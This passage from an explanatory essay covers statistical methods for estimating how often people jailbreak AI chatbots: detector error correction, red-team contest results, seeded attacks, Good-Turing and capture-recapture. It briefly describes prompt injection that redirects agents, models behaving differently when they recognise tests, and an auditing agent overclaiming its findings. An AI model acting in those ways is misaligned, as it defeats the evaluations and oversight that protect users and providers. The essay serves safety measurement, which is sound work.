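By the same calculation, if a provider estimated specificity from a separate test set of 10,000 harmless conversations, and the true specificity were 99.9%, the interval for the invented month would run from roughly 225 to 1,775 jailbreaks. Narrowing it to 800 to 1,200 would require labelling about 150,000 harmless conversations. Reading the 1,799 flags and a sample of unflagged conversations is far more efficient, and it measures the errors on the provider's own traffic.

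An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, shows how much such assumptions can matter. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that the survey's eventual estimate, before adjusting for demographics, was that 1.2% of people had been infected with COVID-19 (interval 0.7% to 1.8%). A reanalysis that allowed for more uncertainty about the test gave an interval of 0% to 2.1%, so the positive results could have reflected an epidemic in progress or been mostly false.

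*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own method of calculating the interval performs poorly because it assumes normally distributed errors. Three of the alternatives it tests treat sensitivity and specificity as known, which makes the interval too narrow when they were estimated from small samples. A bootstrap avoids both problems by redrawing the traffic and the labelled samples many times and recalculating the estimate each time. But if a labelled sample contains no errors, every redraw of it will also contain none, so the interval won't reflect the uncertainty in that error rate.

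Researchers who use language models as judges have recently adopted the same correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for dividing the labelling budget between real cases and others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. If specificity is close to 100%, the formula multiplies an error in the flagged share by about 1.25 when sensitivity is 80%, and by about 5 when it is 20%.

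The same paper considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the detector to adjust them:

prevalence = labelled share + λ × (flagged share of all traffic − flagged share of the labelled sample)

λ sets how much weight the detector gets. Suppose people label a random sample of 10,000 conversations and find 11 jailbreaks, or 0.11%. The detector flags 0.20% of this sample but only 0.18% of all traffic, so the sample probably contains slightly too many jailbreaks. With λ at 0.44, the estimate falls to about 0.10%. This method doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, but it needs newly labelled traffic each time. With Rogan-Gladen, a provider can reuse its old error rates while they remain accurate.

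### Detectors that go out of date

A detector's measured error rates don't stay accurate for long if attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, then tested it on data from the following nine months without updating it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Such a change can look like a fall in jailbreaking. Suppose the sensitivity of the invented provider's detector drops from 80% to 60% while the number of jailbreaks stays at 1,000. The detector now produces 600 true flags and 999 false ones. If the provider still assumes 80% sensitivity, the formula gives 750 jailbreaks, and the provider will report that jailbreaking has fallen by a quarter.

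Piet and colleagues found that weekly retraining prevented most of the decline. Each week, the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct. With both detectors set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained one missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the fixed one missed 4.2%. Retraining on human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own labels.

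This works only if new attacks resemble old ones. When the researchers tested two kinds of automated attack that weren't in their data, the retrained detector caught 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful responses. In real use, it would also have labelled the prompts it missed as harmless and trained on those labels. A second system, which tests whether a suspicious prompt can get a model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. But it is designed to find jailbreaks that work, so a count based on it would leave out many failed attempts.

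These figures don't measure how well a detector catches private attacks. The researchers couldn't use a provider's traffic for privacy reasons, so they built their dataset from public collections. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the prompts that worked. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing vote counts. This gave 3,000 prompts based on only 76 distinct jailbreaks, and they added 900 more from forums and other websites. A detector could catch nearly all of these and still miss most of the jailbreaks a closed group uses.

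The dataset doesn't show how common jailbreaking is either. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, so about 17% of the prompts are jailbreaks, but the researchers chose how many of each to include.

Retraining the detector makes trends harder to follow because each version has different error rates. A provider can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a while and check that the corrected estimates agree. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest whenever they update the model that supplies their risk scores.

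### Why ban totals are not prevalence

Providers publish much more about the accounts they ban than about how common misuse is. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the total number of accounts banned in the second half of 2024. The page was later renamed *System Trust and Reporting*, and its versions of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 give totals for the next three half-years.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals upheld |
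|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but jailbreaking may not have risen. The totals cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic doesn't say how many involved a jailbreak. The first two versions of the page mention only breaches of its Usage Policy, while the last two also mention its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people can use Claude. The later totals could therefore include people banned only for using Claude in an unsupported country.

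The broader wording alone can't explain the latest jump, because the page already used it in January 2026. Anthropic may have gained users, caught more automated sign-ups, enforced its regional rules more strictly or improved its detectors. Misuse may also have increased. The page doesn't give the breakdown needed to tell these explanations apart, or the number of active accounts needed to turn a total into a share.

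Even a ban total that covered only jailbreaking would count accounts rather than people, and it would depend on the share of offending accounts the provider caught. If a better detector raised that share from 10% to 40%, bans would quadruple with no change in users' behaviour.

The mix of bans seems to have changed in 2026, since the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. The appeals don't show how many bans were mistaken, because only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed, and people who believe they did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal than people who were caught jailbreaking.

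### Case reports

Providers also publish detailed reports of misuse. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these accounts because they had enough detail on each to classify the techniques used. The sample amounts to less than 0.06% of all the accounts that Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone.

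The selection probably favours heavy users, who leave more detail behind. The median account used Claude for 16 attack techniques, and 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Neither figure describes the typical person who misuses a chatbot, let alone the typical jailbreaker. The share of accounts in the study rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, though they also saw more accounts whose users asked for help inside networks they had already broken into.

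Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is even more selective. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from spying to fake dating apps, and says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases found so far. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Such reports are good evidence that a type of misuse exists, but counting the cases in successive reports would mostly measure how many the company decided to investigate and write up.

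### A published estimate of rare conversations

A provider can publish prevalence estimates for rare and sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users and the share of messages involved in three kinds of conversation.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
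| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Unlike a ban total, each figure has a stated subject, unit and denominator, but the definitions can differ. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Dividing one by the other therefore wouldn't show how many such messages each person sends.

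OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures, and that the figures may also change materially as its methods improve. It says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

Estimates of the number of users are especially vulnerable to false positives. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a single flag is enough to count a user. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week then has about a 1% chance of being counted, which is 14 times the published figure for psychosis or mania. OpenAI may well require stronger evidence than one flag, but it doesn't publish its detector's error rates, the number of conversations people labelled, or an uncertainty interval, so outsiders can't calculate how far the true figures might be from the published ones.

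Expert review doesn't remove the uncertainty. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's responses to difficult mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. This suggests how much trained people can differ over such conversations, though it isn't the error rate of the prevalence estimates, because the clinicians were rating responses rather than deciding which users showed signs of illness.

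No provider seems to have published a comparable figure for jailbreaking. It would be harder to estimate, because people in distress usually have no reason to disguise their messages from a detector, while jailbreakers often do. For others to check the figure, a provider would need to publish how many unflagged conversations human reviewers read and how many jailbreaks they found in them.

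## What red-team samples can and cannot measure

Providers also collect jailbreaks by hiring red teams, sponsoring public contests and running bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Participants choose to take part and usually work on tasks that the organisers set, so their attacks can prove that a jailbreak is possible but can't show how often people attempt it elsewhere. These attacks can still help with counting, because providers can use them to test detectors and to estimate roughly how many techniques nobody has found yet.

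### Who enters a contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. Participants attempted prompt injection, a relative of jailbreaking in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

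The organisers wrote the 41 scenarios, chose the harmful action in each, showed participants the whole conversation that the agent would see, and switched off extended reasoning on most of the models. Real attackers rarely know so much about their target, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, and say the results don't measure how often such attacks happen. An expert could still do better than the average rate, which includes beginners' failures. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results.

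The sample probably leaves out many of the people a provider most needs to count. The organisers shared the attacks with the companies whose models they targeted, so anyone who wanted to keep using a private method had a good reason not to enter. Criminals probably stayed away too, along with casual jailbreakers who didn't want to spend time on scenarios someone else had set.

Even people who sign up often don't take part. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 504 registrants, of whom 217 were active. About 34% of the active participants, or roughly 15% of all registrants, solved the last of its 11 challenges. Neither percentage applies to the general public.

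The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Its table of success rates gives 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect attacks and 12.7% overall. If participants had split their efforts equally between the two kinds, the overall rate for the same models would have been 16.4%.

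### From a success rate to a number of successes

In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. If attackers elsewhere succeeded at the same rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 320 successes, and a million about 32,000. The contest doesn't measure how many attempts attackers make elsewhere, so that number has to come from logs, surveys or some other source.

A provider that applies a red-team success rate to its own logs also has to count the same kind of attempt that the rate counts. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging if it looked promising, and they made only 67,634 submissions. The success rate per submission is 12.8%. A provider that multiplied all the attempts in its logs by 12.8% would estimate four times as many successes as one that used 3.2%.

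Success rates also depend on how many times an attacker tries. Nguyen and colleagues gave one small model 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak added. By their language-model judge's ratings, no request succeeded when the model responded once to each, but half succeeded when it responded 100 times. To apply a per-request success rate to real users, a provider would need to know how many times those users try before giving up.

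Hard prompts may not even reveal whether a problem is growing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. One used hard prompts, which had provoked misbehaviour before. The other took a representative sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the representative sample predicted it correctly 92% of the time.

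Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. They didn't examine public contests, but if a model is more careful during obvious tests, jailbreaks would succeed less often in those tests than in ordinary use.

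### Seeded attacks

Red-team attacks are more useful for measuring how well a detector works. A provider can plant known attacks in its traffic and count how many the detector flags. Software engineers have used the same idea since the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to a program before testing it. If testers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 others, they have probably found about three-quarters of the program's own errors. The program therefore had about 40 errors of its own, and about 10 remain.

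In an invented month, a provider plants 200 attacks and its detector flags 150, a sensitivity of 75%. Staff confirm 900 real jailbreaks among the other flags. The estimated total is

confirmed cases × attacks planted / planted attacks flagged = 900 × 200 / 150 = 1,200.

Staff have already removed the false flags, so the count needs correcting only for sensitivity. The 900 must exclude the planted attacks and any cases found only through tips or other investigations, because the measured sensitivity applies only to the detector.

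The calculation assumes that real attacks are as easy to detect as the planted ones. If people in private groups use less familiar methods, the same 900 cases imply a larger total.

| Detectability of real attacks relative to planted ones | Sensitivity to real attacks | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 75% | 1,200 |
| Two-thirds | 50% | 1,800 |
| Half | 37.5% | 2,400 |
| One-fifth | 15% | 6,000 |

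Sampling error matters much less than this assumption. With 200 planted attacks, the 95% interval for the first row runs from about 1,120 to 1,310. Planting 2,000 would narrow it to about 1,170 to 1,230, but if real attacks were half as detectable as the planted ones, the true total would still be 2,400. A difference that large is quite plausible, since Tehabsim and colleagues found larger differences in detectability between families of attack.

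Contest entries are convenient attacks to plant, but they may make the detector look better than it is. Dziemian and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, so it would measure sensitivity to successful attacks rather than to all attempts. The companies also received the attacks on their own models and may have trained detectors on them. A fairer test would use new attacks by people who had never seen the detector's training data, and would report sensitivity separately for each attack family. The provider should also send these attacks from accounts that look ordinary, in case its detector uses account history.

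Planted attacks can measure detection only in the places where they were planted. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which an AI agent checked a web application containing four planted defects. The agent read all four affected files in full but flagged only two of the defects. It never opened 25 of the application's 100 files, but none of the planted defects was in those, so the test measured only how well the agent recognised problems in files it read. In another of the paper's examples, the agent skipped 85 of 221 files, including one that contained a planted item.

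A provider could make the same mistake by planting attacks only in the traffic it already monitors. It would then learn nothing about unmonitored traffic, such as the contractor chats that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on. Chance is also a serious problem when a test plants as few as four items, because detecting two of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

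### Techniques that nobody has found yet

Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey insects in a rainforest. They catch some species many times and others only once, and they want to know how many species they have missed. If they are still catching many species for the first time, the survey is probably far from complete.

The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a sample contains *n* individuals and *f*₁ species appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next individual belongs to a new species is

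*f*₁ / *n*.

For jailbreaks, each finding is an individual and its technique is its species. Suppose a red team reports 400 successful attacks, and 60 of the techniques appear only once. The estimate is 60/400, or 15%. This works because the 60 findings that use those techniques are the only ones whose technique doesn't appear among the other 399, so a finding chosen at random has a 15% chance of using a technique that no other finding uses.

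The 15% is the chance that the red team's next finding will use a new technique. It isn't the share of all techniques that remain undiscovered, which could be much larger if most techniques are very rare. It also doesn't measure how many people are jailbreaking, because one undiscovered technique could have one user or 10,000.

A sample of 400 is fairly small for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from *N* samples is within

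1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*N*)

of the true value. For 400 findings and 95% confidence, this is about 26 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 41%. A margin of 5 points would require about 10,300 findings. The guarantee holds for every possible mix of techniques, so the actual error will usually be smaller.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the program behaviour it triggers corresponds to a species. In trials on six open-source programs, totalling 8.2 months of computing time, the estimates had fairly little bias and became more accurate as testing continued. They worked even though the tool chose new inputs partly based on earlier results, which breaks the assumption of independent sampling.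 Their reliability is still an open question, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes further checks on estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach.

The same statistics can help a red team decide whether to continue. The formulas in Böhme (2018), *Assurance in Software Testing*, also use the number of species seen exactly twice. If 30 techniques appear exactly twice, Chao's estimator, a standard tool in ecology, suggests that about 60 techniques remain undiscovered. Another 400 findings should then reveal about 38 of them and reduce the chance that the next finding is a new technique from 15% to about 5.5%.

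Böhme warns that such estimates cover only the faults a checker can recognise. If a red team's judge labels a certain kind of harmful answer as harmless, the sample will never include the techniques that produce it, even among those seen once.

The way a programme pays people can also distort the estimate. If a bounty pays only for the first report of each technique, few people will report one that somebody else has already claimed. Nearly every technique will then appear only once, and the estimate will be close to 100% however thorough the search has been. If contestants instead copy what has already worked, fewer techniques will appear only once, and the estimate will be too low.

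The result also depends on how finely staff divide the techniques. Sorting the 400 findings into 20 broad groups might leave no group with only one finding, so the estimate would be zero. If staff counted every variation in wording as a separate technique, the estimate could approach 100%. A provider should choose its categories before seeing the result and use the same ones each time.

Testers who check the estimate every day and stop when it looks low enough are likely to stop on a day when it is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* with an upper limit that remains valid however often testers check it. They tried it on sessions in which people used AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the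 chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%. They point out that the limit treats all failures equally, however much damage they would do.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing to cover not only conditions a system has never encountered but also those it has encountered too few times for its performance to be reliable. This would suit a red team, because one example of a technique proves that the technique exists but is far from enough to measure how well a detector catches it.

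Researchers have also begun to estimate how complete AI models' security audits are. *VSAT* (2026), a preprint by Daishiro Hirashima cited in Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), does this for audits of web applications. It treats each of several audit "lenses" as a separate search and uses capture-recapture, which estimates what all the searches missed from how much their findings overlap. Theodoro notes that in software inspection this method fails when the searches depend on one another. Lenses that run on the same language model could well miss the same flaws, which would make an audit look more complete than it is.

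### From a small test to a large deployment

A red team might make a thousand attempts on a model that will later face millions. An attack that never works in the test could still work occasionally at that scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from the small test.

One method estimates the probability that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour in a single response, rather than recording the prompt as a success or failure. It then examines how this probability rises among the most dangerous prompts. Suppose only one prompt in *n* has a probability of at least *p* of producing the behaviour. The method assumes that, for large *n*, −log *p* falls by the same proportion every time *n* grows tenfold.

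In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt works once in a million tries and the one-in-1,000 prompt works once in 10,000. So −log₁₀ *p*, where *p* is the chance that a prompt works, falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to 2.67 and then 1.78, the one-in-10,000 prompt should work about once in 460 tries and the one-in-100,000 prompt about once in 60. The provider can expect to encounter both, although the test contained neither.

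Jones and colleagues tested whether results from a small set of prompts can predict results for a larger one, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A provider could use forecasts this accurate to detect a danger it hasn't yet seen, but a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Each forecast is based on the ten most dangerous prompts in the small set, so it is also sensitive to which prompts that set includes.

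The method assumes that prompts in the test and in real use come from the same mix. This was true in the experiment because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study shifts in the mix, and that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

A forecast based on red-team prompts can be badly wrong if real attackers use even a slightly different mix of methods. If red-team prompts work once in 10,000 tries, a provider would expect 100 successes from a million real attempts. But if 1% of those attempts use a private method that works once in 20 tries, that method alone produces 500 successes, for a total of about 600. A larger red-team test with the same kinds of prompts wouldn't correct the error.

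Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the mix of conversations matters in ordinary use. To predict GPT-5.4's behaviour, they had it continue conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2, then repeated this with conversations begun with GPT-5.4 itself. Switching between the two sets changed the estimated rate of each type of misbehaviour by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Predictions based on older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

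This is reassuring about ordinary users, whose requests seem to change slowly, but much less so about people who hide. The study excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, traffic from software that connects directly to the models, and everyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Careful jailbreakers are probably more common in that traffic. Rare failures are also hard to detect. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. That rate works out to about a 10% chance of seeing even one.

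If testers know how their mix of attacks differs from the real one, they can correct for it. Li and colleagues weight each result by how common that kind of task is in real use, divided by how common it is in the test. For example, if a family of attacks makes up half of a red team's attempts but a tenth of real ones, each of its results gets a weight of 0.2. A provider could estimate the real mix from its confirmed cases, but those overrepresent attacks that its detector catches easily. Weighting also can't account for private methods that no red-teamer has tried, because the test has no results for them.

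## Estimating the unseen from the overlap of several lists

Two providers that each catch some jailbreakers can estimate how many neither caught by checking how many people appear on both lists. This is capture-recapture, which researchers who work with records about people often call multiple systems estimation. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, explains the method with the example of a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches another 100 and finds that 20 have marks. The second catch contains a fifth of the marked fish. If it also contains a fifth of all the fish, the pond holds 500.

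*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the method to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. It also describes nearly two centuries of argument about the method's assumptions, starting with the statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who gave up the method after a critic questioned its assumptions.

### Two lists

Each provider's list of confirmed jailbreakers is one catch. Let *A* be the number of actors on the first list, *B* the number on the second, and *m* the number on both. The second provider caught *m*/*A* of the people on the first list. If it caught the same share of all *N* jailbreakers, then *B*/*N* = *m*/*A*, so

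*N* = *A* × *B* / *m*.

In a hypothetical year, one provider confirms 400 jailbreakers, another confirms 250, and 50 are on both lists. The second provider therefore caught 50 of the first provider's 400, or 12.5%. If it also caught 12.5% of all jailbreakers, there are 250 / 0.125 = 2,000 in total. The two providers have seen 400 + 250 − 50 = 600 of them, so 1,400 are on neither list.

This formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, tends to run high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

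*N* = (*A* + 1)(*B* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

For the invented lists, Chapman's formula gives about 1,973, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,525 to 2,420. The correction matters more for short lists. With 40 actors on one list, 25 on the other and 5 on both, the simple formula gives 200 and Chapman's gives 177. One match fewer would raise the simple estimate by 50, while one more would lower it by only 33, so chance errors don't cancel out.

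### How jailbreaking breaks the assumptions

The interval accounts only for chance. The estimate also requires that the second provider caught the same share of the first list as of the whole population, which depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | How jailbreaking could break it | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The population stays the same | People start, quit or move on after a ban | Too high if the lists cover different periods |
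| The providers match records correctly | One actor uses a different email address with each provider | Too high if they miss matches, too low if they match different people |
| The lists are independent | One provider tips off the other | Too low |
| Everyone is equally likely to be caught | Careless people are easy to catch everywhere, and careful people are hard to catch anywhere | Too low |
| Everyone could appear on either list | Some people use only one provider, and others run a downloaded model | Too high because of people who use one provider, but people who use neither aren't in the estimate at all |

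Turnover can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose there are always 2,000 jailbreakers, but half of them are replaced between the periods that the two lists cover. The expected overlap falls from 50 to 25, and the estimate doubles to 4,000, even though only 3,000 people were ever active. Providers can avoid most of this error by using lists that cover the same dates. If their records cover different but overlapping periods, *Wider applications for dual and multiple system estimation* (van der Heijden and Cruyff, 2020) discusses how to use them.

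Differences in how easily people get caught are harder to deal with. Suppose there are 500 careless jailbreakers and 4,500 careful ones, and each provider has a 40% chance of catching any careless one and a 2% chance of catching any careful one. Each provider's list will contain about 200 careless and 90 careful jailbreakers. About 82 will be on both lists, nearly all of them careless, so the formula will give an estimate of about 1,030 jailbreakers instead of 5,000.

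If the providers could tell the two groups apart, they could estimate each separately. Their estimate of the careless group would probably be good, because they would expect 80 of its members to be on both lists. But they would expect only about two careful jailbreakers to be on both, so that estimate would depend mostly on luck. One match would give an estimate of 8,100 careful jailbreakers, and three would give 2,700.

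Binette and Steorts prove that this kind of variation always makes a two-list estimate too low in large samples if each person is equally easy to catch on both lists. In one of their examples, the two lists together contain 20% of the population, and the estimate is five-ninths of the true total.

The error disappears if just one of the lists catches everyone with equal probability, because that list then includes the same share of the careless people as of the careful ones. A provider could try to build such a list by auditing random accounts instead of relying on its detector. However, the audit would have to be very large to find many jailbreakers, and reviewers would still miss some of the careful ones.

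### Tip-offs and specialists

Lists are dependent if being on one changes a person's chance of being on the other. The odds ratio measures this by comparing the odds of being on provider B's list for people on provider A's list with the odds for everyone else. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, give a formula that for two lists amounts to

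odds ratio = (number on both × number on neither) / (number only on A × number only on B).

The invented lists have 50 people on both, 350 only on A and 200 only on B. Rearranging the formula gives

number on neither = odds ratio × 350 × 200 / 50 = odds ratio × 1,400.

| Odds ratio | On neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 700 | 1,300 |
| 1 (independent lists) | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 3,400 |

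The providers would see the same counts of 400, 250 and 50 in every row. In the last row, people on A's list have odds of 50 to 350, or 1 to 7, of being on B's list, while everyone else has odds of 200 to 2,800, or 1 to 14.

Tip-offs raise the odds ratio, so an estimate that assumes independence will be too low. Suppose the true total is 2,000, and A's tip-offs help B confirm 40 people from A's list whom it would otherwise have missed. B's list grows to 290 and the overlap to 90, so the estimate falls to about 1,290. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) report that the Lincoln-Petersen and Chapman estimates are too low if being caught once makes people more likely to be caught again.

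Provider B can avoid most of this error by recording how it found each case and leaving out those it found only through A. The providers should also check for shared outside sources. If a security company reports the same accounts to both, the overlap will grow even if the providers never contact each other.

By contrast, the estimate is too high when some attackers use only one provider. Suppose there are 3,000 jailbreakers, of whom 1,000 use only A, 1,000 use only B and 1,000 use both. Provider A catches 20% of its 2,000 (400 people), and B catches 12.5% of its 2,000 (250 people). Only the 1,000 people who use both can appear on both lists, and about 25 of them will. The estimate is therefore 4,000, which is 1,000 too high. A ban can also raise the estimate if it makes people more careful when they move to another service.

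The errors from tip-offs and specialisation can partly cancel out. In the example with 3,000 jailbreakers, ten successful tip-offs from A to B would raise B's list to 260 and the overlap to 35, giving an estimate of about 2,970, close to the true number. Forty tip-offs would reduce the estimate to about 1,785. To tell whether an estimate was accurate only because the errors cancelled out, the providers would need to know how they found their cases and which services people use.

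### Three or more lists

A third list can reveal some of the dependence between the other two. Suppose a security company has its own list of 290 jailbreakers, and the holders of all three lists compare records.

| | On the company's list | Not on the company's list |
|---|---|---|
| On both providers' lists | 10 | 40 |
| Only on A's list | 50 | 300 |
| Only on B's list | 30 | 170 |
| On neither provider's list | 200 | Unknown |

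The first column is complete and gives an odds ratio between the providers' lists of (10 × 200) / (50 × 30), or 1.33, for people the company knows about. This suggests that the providers tend to catch the same people. If the odds ratio is also 1.33 for people the company doesn't know about, the missing number is 1.33 × 300 × 170 / 40, or 1,700. The three lists contain 800 different people, so the estimated total is 2,500, compared with 2,000 from the providers' lists alone.

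Log-linear models extend this calculation to any number of lists. They treat the logarithm of the expected number in each cell of the table as the sum of a constant, a term for each list that reflects how many people it catches, and a term for each pair of lists that reflects their dependence. A three-way term allows the dependence between two lists to differ between people who are on the third list and people who aren't.

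Three lists give seven known counts, but the full model has eight terms. Analysts therefore usually set the three-way term to zero, which in the example means assuming the odds ratio is 1.33 in both columns. Adding lists doesn't remove the problem. Five lists give 31 known counts and 32 terms, so analysts still have to make an assumption about the five-way term.

No one can test this assumption from the lists alone, because only the missing count could contradict it. If the odds ratio in the second column were 2.67, 3,400 people would be on no list, and if it were 0.67, 850 would be. The seven known counts would be the same in both cases. A security company that finds people on forums might know mostly careless jailbreakers, and there is no particular reason to expect the same dependence among people who never post.

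Binette and Steorts give a formula for the resulting error. In large samples, the relative error in the total is

*p*₀(e^γ − 1),

where *p*₀ is the share of the population on no list and e^γ is the estimated number of unseen people divided by the true number. If the model finds only half of the unseen people, the total will be 40% too low if 80% of the population is unseen, but only 2.5% too low if 5% is unseen. The method is therefore least reliable for populations that are mostly hidden.

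When some people are easier to catch than others, adding lists improves the estimate only up to a point. In Binette and Steorts' calculations, using three lists instead of two reduced the error considerably, but using up to six made little further difference. With about three-quarters of the population unseen, the estimate was still about half the true total, even when people differed only moderately in how easily they were caught.

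### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

British researchers have argued for years about whether such models can produce a useful estimate. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, started with 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery the National Crime Agency had identified for 2013. They came from five lists, one each from local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organisations, the police and the Agency combined, other government bodies, and the public. Only 221 people were on more than one list.

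Silverman assumed all three-way and higher terms were zero, and added terms for pairs of lists one at a time, as long as each improved the model. The final model included six of the ten possible pair terms. It gave a total of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims, including the 2,744 already known.

The model included both kinds of dependence that could affect lists of jailbreakers. People known to local authorities were more likely to also be known to charities or the police, perhaps because these bodies referred cases to one another. People known to charities were less likely to also be known to government bodies, which Silverman suggested might reflect some charities' reluctance to share information. Silverman called the findings tentative, but they became part of the government's case for the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

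Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) made two main objections in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*. One was that Silverman had used the same data to choose the terms and calculate the interval, which made the interval too narrow. When they included all ten pairs, the estimate barely changed, but the interval widened to 6,155–20,761.

They then simulated 10,000 datasets from a model with all ten pairs and a known answer. Intervals from the full model contained the true number 94.4% of the time, while the 95% intervals from the method that selected terms contained it only 39.1% of the time. The selection method also overestimated the number of unseen victims, averaging 12,193 when the true number was 8,432.

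The other objection was that nobody had justified leaving out the three-way terms. Whitehead and colleagues started with a model that included all of them, then removed those that didn't improve it enough. Their estimate was 5,552, about half of Silverman's, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485 that doesn't overlap with his. One of the two standard measures for choosing between models favoured Silverman's model, and the other favoured the critics'.

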